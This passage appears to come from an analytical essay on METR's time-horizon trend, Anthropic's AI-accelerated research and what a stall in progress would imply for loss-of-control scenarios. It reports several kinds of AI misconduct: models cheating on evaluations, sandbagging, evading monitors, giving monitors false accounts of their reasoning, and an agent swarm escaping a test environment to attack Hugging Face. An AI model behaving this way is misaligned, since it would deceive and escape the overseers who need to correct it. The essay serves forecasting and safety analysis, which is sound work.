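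The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

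The index covers well-specified tasks, so a doubling of its growth rate does not mean that progress on open-ended research has doubled. METR's horizons also don't clearly show the same acceleration. Greenblatt estimates that horizons were doubling about every 4.4 months in 2025. If they grew 1.9 times as fast, they would double every 2.3 months, near the fast end of METR's November interval. The figure of 1.4 for all developers would give 3.2 months, much closer to METR's estimate of 3.6. This conversion assumes that horizons and the index move together, which is only roughly true.

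Unreleased models could account for some of the difference, since METR's chart shows only public ones. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, but that the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule this out. If he is right, the public chart would lag behind progress inside the company.

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although it thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. METR had no control group. Anthropic was also changing its computing power and staff over the same period, and nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without AI.

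*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra treats a model's capabilities as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods, so their growth rates add. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate c, and efficiency used to grow at rate m, doubling the total growth rate requires efficiency to grow at c + 2m. That is three times its old rate if c equals m, or 2.5 times if c is half of m. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

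Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. If computing power stays on its old path, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, she raises the labour estimate to about tenfold, which is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

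The tenfold figure depends heavily on assuming that the two inputs matter equally. If labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the first step would give three to five times as much labour, and with a weight of 0.3 it would give 10 to 39 times as much. The staff reports are weak confirmation, because people have badly misjudged their own gains from AI before. If computing power for experiments grew faster than usual, researchers would not have needed such a large speed-up.

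Readers can't check METR's explanation directly, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version, says the redactions include the reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration. Mowshowitz says they also include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. According to METR, Anthropic withheld the confidential details because they might help its competitors move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public with a benchmark trend and METR's judgement about its cause.

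Anthropic's public and private accounts had already differed in emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI as having sped up its research significantly, but not yet twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

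The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress as a threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If Anthropic published a table of success rates by task length, as OpenAI did, outsiders could compare its agents with METR's trend, and the table would probably reveal little about how Anthropic trains its models.

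## What a stall, a reversal or a failure to transfer would imply for loss-of-control scenarios

Anthropic's mid-July models could have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research and still have posed little catastrophic risk, as METR judged, because faster research is only one step towards loss of control. A scenario like *AI 2027* relies on five premises, and METR's chart tests some of them much better than others:

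| Premise | What the horizon trend can show |
|---|---|
| Task horizons keep growing | Tests this directly, for public models |
| The growth transfers to AI research | Tests this only alongside a horizon for real research |
| Automated research speeds up AI progress | Tests this weakly, through changes in the doubling time |
| The resulting systems pursue goals that people did not intend | Nothing direct |
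| People cannot correct or stop those systems | Very little |

### What continued growth would leave open

A task horizon measures what an agent can do, so an obedient model and a treacherous one with the same skills would have the same horizon. If the best public model reaches 200 hours in July 2027, as predicted, that would only weaken the objection that AI won't be capable enough for loss of control any time soon. It wouldn't help show whether AI will turn against people or follow instructions, since people who expect either could have forecast the same number.

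Cheating is a partial exception, because when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it was trying to pass in a way its instructions were not meant to allow. But METR learned this by reviewing the attempts, and the horizon itself doesn't show it.

The evidence about goals therefore has to come from elsewhere, and people who disagree about much else about AI accept some of it. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), authors from both camps write that alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people want and expect, is unsolved. They expect AI systems to remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that evaluations miss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly wrote of modern AI that "we cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default", in an essay quoted in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

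Longer horizons can make it both easier and harder for people to correct such systems. In its progress report for September to November 2025, METR found that models with longer horizons were better at monitoring other models and at evading monitors. Monitoring has since become harder in at least one respect. Companies have relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but according to Kahn, Pachocki says that advanced models can manipulate that text and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing out any reasoning.

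A takeover may also require more than skill at research. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander's summary of the scenario he co-wrote, misaligned AI moves against humans in 2030 at the earliest, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. METR's tasks are almost all done on a computer, so they don't show how soon AI could run power stations and chip factories.

Informed people now disagree most about the premise that automated research speeds up progress. Cotra argues that the gains could compound, since better AI helps researchers build the next AI faster, and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But in a September 2026 note, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes delegating tasks, automating them, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors) and an intelligence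 explosion, and argues that none of these amounts to the next. He cites software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

Tadepalli objects that if Anthropic's computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model would predict overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli also calculates that OpenAI's staff survey implies researchers working about 1.3 times as fast, far below the 12-fold speed-up that staff at Anthropic report.

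Horizon data could help settle this argument. If research automation greatly speeds up progress, horizons should start doubling faster. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months throughout 2027, METR's forecast would be correct, but this would still be some evidence against rapid self-improvement, unless new ideas were becoming harder to find just fast enough to cancel out the gain from automation.

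### What a stall would do to the dates

A stall would contradict the premise that horizons keep growing at the predicted rate. Its effect on the dates depends on whether growth slows down, pauses or ends. The next table starts from 43 hours in November 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours:

| Growth after November 2026 | One-month horizon (167 hours) | One-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.6 months | June 2027 | July 2028 |
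| Stops for a year, then doubles every 3.6 months | June 2028 | July 2029 |
| Doubles every 7 months | January 2028 | February 2030 |
| Doubles every 12 months | November 2028 | May 2032 |
| Stops for good | Never | Never |

If task horizons grew half as fast, a one-year horizon would arrive about 19 months later, in early 2030. That delay is long for a company planning its safety work, but many people would still call early 2030 a short timeline. Slower progress would similarly delay the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of within 2027.

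Some forecasts with short timelines already allow for a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 and still gave a median of three years to artificial general intelligence. A slowdown in those years would therefore be little reason to change the forecast.

The cause of a stall matters as much as its length. Suppose the rate of horizon growth is proportional to how fast computing power and research effort grow. If investors lose patience and that growth halves, the predicted doubling time rises from 3.6 to 7.2 months, which is slow enough to count as a stall. The relation between inputs and horizons would still hold. The right response would be to delay the scenario's dates to when the computing power is now likely to arrive, and to bring them forward again if investment recovered. Lifland and Kokotajlo already expected slower growth in both training compute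 and human labour.

A stall while spending kept growing at its old rate would be much stronger evidence. It would mean that each extra unit of computing power was producing less improvement than before, and companies could not restore the old rate just by raising more money. They would need a new method, and nobody can use a trend line to predict when one will arrive.

Companies might also slow down on purpose, which Pachocki hopes will become common until the industry agrees on safety standards. Such a stall would reveal little about what AI could have achieved at full speed, but it would be mildly reassuring about control, because it would show that people were still able to stop.

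### How far a one-year stall should move a believer

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a stall should change someone's mind. Let S be the claim that AI able to replace top human researchers will arrive by the end of 2029. Then

odds on S after the stall = odds on S before × P(stall if S is true) / P(stall if S is false)

Suppose someone gives S a 70% chance, which is odds of 7 to 3. They think a one-year stall in the best models, with spending still growing, has a 10% chance if S is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Seeing that stall would divide their odds by four, lowering their confidence from 70% to 37%. Someone who started at 50% would end at 20%, and someone who started at 90% would end at 69%.

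These likelihoods are illustrative. The 10% is above zero because a company could find a new method after a flat year, or METR's suite might not test the skills that matter for research. The 40% is well below 100% because AI could be slow to replace researchers even if horizons grew on schedule, for example if the growth didn't transfer.

A year without a stall should raise the believer's confidence in S from 70% to 78%, because such a year has a 90% chance if S is true and a 60% chance if it is false. A stall would lower it by much more, because the believer expected it less. Anyone who plans to change their estimate after only one of these outcomes is being inconsistent.

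If spending had already slowed, the same stall would be less surprising to everyone. With a 50% chance of a stall if the believer is right and a 70% chance if the believer is wrong, the believer's confidence would fall only from 70% to about 63%, though the believer should already have lowered it when spending slowed.

The calculation also depends on what the believer sees as the alternative to short timelines. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly, but in their co-written *Common Ground* essay they agreed that AI might beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. On their view, a stall in benchmark horizons is not especially likely. A believer who takes their view as the main alternative might give a stall a 10% chance if timelines are short and a 15% chance if they are not. A stall would then lower the believer's confidence in short timelines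 only from 70% to 61%.

The effect on the risk of losing control is smaller still. Suppose the believer puts that risk at 20% if S is true and 8% if AI arrives later, because safety research would have more time. Their overall estimate falls from 16.4% before the stall to 12.4% after it. If they instead put the risk with later arrival at 2%, their overall estimate falls from 14.6% to 8.6%. The size of the drop therefore depends a good deal on how much they think extra time would help, and METR's chart provides no evidence about that.

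### When the strongest models stay inside the companies

All this assumes the stall is real. METR's chart shows public models, so it could also flatten because companies wait longer before releasing their best work.

Suppose the best internal horizon doubles every T months and companies release each model after a delay. If the delay itself grows by r months every month, then

public doublings per month = (1 − r) / T

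If T is 3.6 months, the public doubling time reaches seven months when r is about 0.49. The delay would have to grow by nearly six months over a year, for example from two months to eight. The public chart would then show a stall even though the models inside the companies were still improving at the same rate.

A change of this size is plausible. Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources said that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. People inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. The sources are anonymous and give no figure for how far ahead the models are. But OpenAI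 told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

Holding back a finished model leaves progress out of the trend, while postponing training slows the progress itself.

Suppose the believer in the earlier example sees a 25% chance that companies would hold back enough to flatten the public chart if S is true, and a 10% chance if it is false, since stronger models give them more reason to worry. A public stall then has a 32.5% chance if S is true and a 46% chance if it is false. A stall would therefore lower the believer's confidence from 70% to 62%, rather than to 37% as before.

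Outsiders have a few ways to check. Unreleased models sometimes produce public results, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented using a research version of Claude. Companies also disclose some internal scores. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up at Anthropic from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that companies run their models with far more computing power than outsiders can afford, so the same model can do more inside a company than outside.

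If companies hold models back because they can't control them, a flat public chart would be a sign of danger. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give human monitors a false account of it. The public would see slower progress just as the last two premises were becoming more plausible. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Both sides in the *Common Ground* essay agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic.

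### What a reversal would mean

A reversal would look like the clearest failure, since the trend predicts a tenfold rise in a year, but analysts would first have to rule out causes of lower scores that have little to do with ability. The scoring may have changed, as the dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A company may have released a smaller, cheaper model as its new flagship and kept the larger one for its own use.

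Safeguards could also lower a score. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, and a model with strict safeguards may refuse them. Suppose these make up 15% of the tasks near a model's 50% horizon, and a new version refuses them all. Its success rate at that length would fall from 50% to 42.5%. With GPT-5's slope, this would shorten the horizon by about 30%, although the new version is as capable as the old one. Researchers could check for this by comparing the two versions only on tasks that neither refuses, or by testing the new one without its safeguards.

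The model might also have failed on purpose, which METR has warned that capable models may do in evaluations. If so, the lower score would support the loss-of-control argument, because a model that hides its abilities from evaluators is pursuing a goal they did not intend and is harder to correct. Anyone reassured by a reversal should therefore first check whether the new model's failures are strange for its ability, such as missing easy tasks after solving harder ones of the same kind.

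If a reversal survived all these checks, it would suggest that developers were trading some ability for something else, such as lower cost, or that their newest training methods were making models worse. It would be a stronger reason than a stall to doubt that recent methods can be extended much further. But anyone with access to the older, stronger model could keep using it. A reversal in new models would therefore set back a company's own research no more than a stall would, and it would delay the dates in loss-of-control scenarios by about as much.

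### What a failure to transfer would delay

At 50% success, the horizon on METR's suite is roughly 15 times the one in OpenAI's records of delegated research. If that gap stays constant, real research follows the same curve with a delay of

3.6 × log2(15) ≈ 14 months

A constant gap postpones the scenario by little more than a year, even if it looks large on a chart. Each further doubling of the gap would add 3.6 months.

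The delay becomes much longer if the gap keeps widening. The table starts from OpenAI's October 2026 figures and gives the time until agents can do delegated research tasks that take a person a working month:

| Success rate | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Months to 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 hours | 3.6 months (constant gap) | 22 | August 2028 |
| 50% | 2.5 hours | 5 months (OpenAI's records, March to October) | 30 | April 2029 |
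| 50% | 2.5 hours | 7 months | 42 | April 2030 |
| 80% | 16 minutes | 3.6 months | 33 | July 2029 |
| 80% | 16 minutes | 19 months (OpenAI's records, March to October) | 177 | 2041 |

The fit behind the last row is too fragile to treat 2041 as a forecast, but it shows why reliability matters so much to this dispute. If automating research requires agents that rarely fail, and their reliability in real work is improving as slowly as the fit implies, short timelines are wrong by more than a decade. If half-reliable agents are enough, extending the same records gives a date of about April 2029.

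Agents that succeed only about half the time may well speed up research where their failures are easy to spot. A failure to transfer could therefore delay full automation without preventing research from speeding up first.

A stall, a reversal or a failure to transfer would have a fairly clear safety benefit, because people will keep seeing what agents do as long as agents need them to set goals, rescue failed attempts and judge results. Narayanan considers this human bottleneck essential for staying in control. He thinks oversight can work without a person checking every task, provided people are involved at enough points in the process. He thinks this oversight could fail under "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI improves itself without human involvement, and he would regulate that loop directly.

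The 15-fold gap measured in research may also be the wrong one for judging whether an AI system could escape. Breaking into a computer gives an attacker quick and clear feedback, much like the tasks in METR's suite, so agents may be considerably better at hacking than at research. Applying the research gap to escape would reduce GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon to less than three hours, but that estimate could be too low, so poor transfer to research is not by itself a reason to worry less about security.

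### Routes that need no long horizon

Even if horizons stopped growing today, people could still lose control of AI in some ways, such as by giving many agents wide access at once. An attack can succeed if just one of many attempts works, whereas a long project needs every essential part to work. Suppose agents try to break into 200 separate systems, with a 2% chance of success on each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%.

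An incident of roughly this kind has already happened. Kahn reports that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI paused some of its training in response. Evidence later emerged that another swarm had taken over a page on a German wiki, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. METR has since investigated how the agents in the Hugging Face attack behaved, reasoned and collaborated.

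The attack is good evidence that groups of agents can act against their developer's intentions outside a test. It is weaker evidence that short horizons are enough for this, since Mills says unreleased models were responsible, and their horizons may have been long. People regained control, and for a loss of control to last, the agents would have to keep their access while defenders tried to remove them, which seems to require some ability to sustain a plan.

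People could also hand over control without any attack. An AI system that runs a power grid or a weapons system can do great damage through a series of decisions that would each take a person no more than a few minutes. Both camps in the *Common Ground* essay oppose giving current AI autonomous control over critical systems. This danger depends on what people let AI do, so a stall might increase it if several quiet years made them careless.

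A research organisation might lose control in a similar way. In a statement quoted by Narayanan, OpenAI warned that recursive self-improvement could leave people unable to oversee research processes they no longer understand. OpenAI was describing full automation, but thousands of short automated tasks could create a similar problem if nobody could follow how they fitted together. Narayanan proposes keeping people involved throughout, but this would work only if they still understood enough to notice a problem.

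### What would change each side's mind

A stall would affect the AI Futures Project most, but less than it would have earlier in the year. In April 2026 the group called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI would automate coding. By November it relied mainly on the acceleration at Anthropic. A year earlier, expectations about the same kind of speed-up had moved its dates later. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before then.

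The AI Futures Project has not named a result that would make it give up the forecast. Its past revisions suggest that it could do so if a new assessment found that Anthropic's acceleration had faded or had come mainly from computing power. A year without growth in METR's measured time horizons would probably change the project's predicted dates but not its larger view. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expected self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years, which means as late as 2035 if counted from 2025. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause because they think companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace researchers, so they would regard a stall caused by a pause as a success.

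In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that growing capability leads directly to loss of control. They count even technologies as disruptive as electricity as "normal". They argue that new methods have to be turned into products, which people and organisations then have to adopt, and that each stage can go only so fast. They therefore expect the large effects to take decades. In the meantime, they think people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

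In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because the limits on powerful AI are mostly outside the technology and better design can't remove them. They also think AI is fairly easy to control without aligning it. They were surprised when disappointment with GPT-5 won them supporters, since they think neither a poor release nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their position. If they are right, a stall, a reversal or a failure to transfer would not confirm their view, nor would years of steady horizon growth refute it.

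They have said more clearly than most what would count against their view. They accept that it will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, within a decade of 2025. They also think they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They plan to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields, which they say would challenge their theses much more strongly.

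The weakest point in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is the claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The attack on Hugging Face began in a testing environment. They could answer that giving agents access to computers is already deployment, but then the slow adoption they describe offers little protection, because AI companies adopt their own models almost immediately. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for each workday of its human researchers. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes another possible way around the barriers to adoption. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China create special economic zones where fewer of those barriers apply.

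The two camps also jointly predicted in late 2025 that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis about a year later makes that prediction look poor. A mathematician was involved, so it is debatable whether the discovery was independent, but neither camp seems to have expected a result like this so soon.

Naam accepts that AI is impressive but objects to how forecasters infer imminent superintelligence from benchmarks. He mainly disputes the premise that horizon growth transfers to research, and he wants forecasts of self-improvement to start from what agents achieve in real work. Another year of comparable published records from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would test his claim that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. The claim would be wrong if the 80% horizon in real work grew as fast as METR's. If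 the real-work horizon stayed below an hour while METR's passed a working week, his critics would have to explain why.

For others, the risk doesn't depend on short timelines. If nobody knows how to align a system more capable than its overseers, that system is dangerous whether it arrives in 2028 or 2045. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full self-improvement is not inevitable, but that it might increase the risk of humans losing control if it comes. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post concerned more with national security, similarly argues that AI's effects could be gradual at first without making it a technology like any other.

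People who hold this view should barely change their minds about the underlying danger after a stall, though they should welcome the extra time. Progress in alignment and monitoring should change their minds instead. Pachocki comes closest to stating such a condition, although he expects rapid progress. He wrote that companies should expand AI systems only as far as their confidence in safety allows, and that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. He also sees a reason to continue, because defending against dangerous AI may require more capable AI.

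A loss-of-control view that gives no dates is harder to refute than *AI 2027*, so its supporters need other predictions that could fail. For example, they could forecast how often monitors will catch models told to secretly sabotage their work, and whether that rate will fall as horizons grow. If monitors kept catching nearly every attempt by models with horizons of several months, the premise that people cannot correct such systems would look much weaker, even if METR's trend line were still rising quickly.
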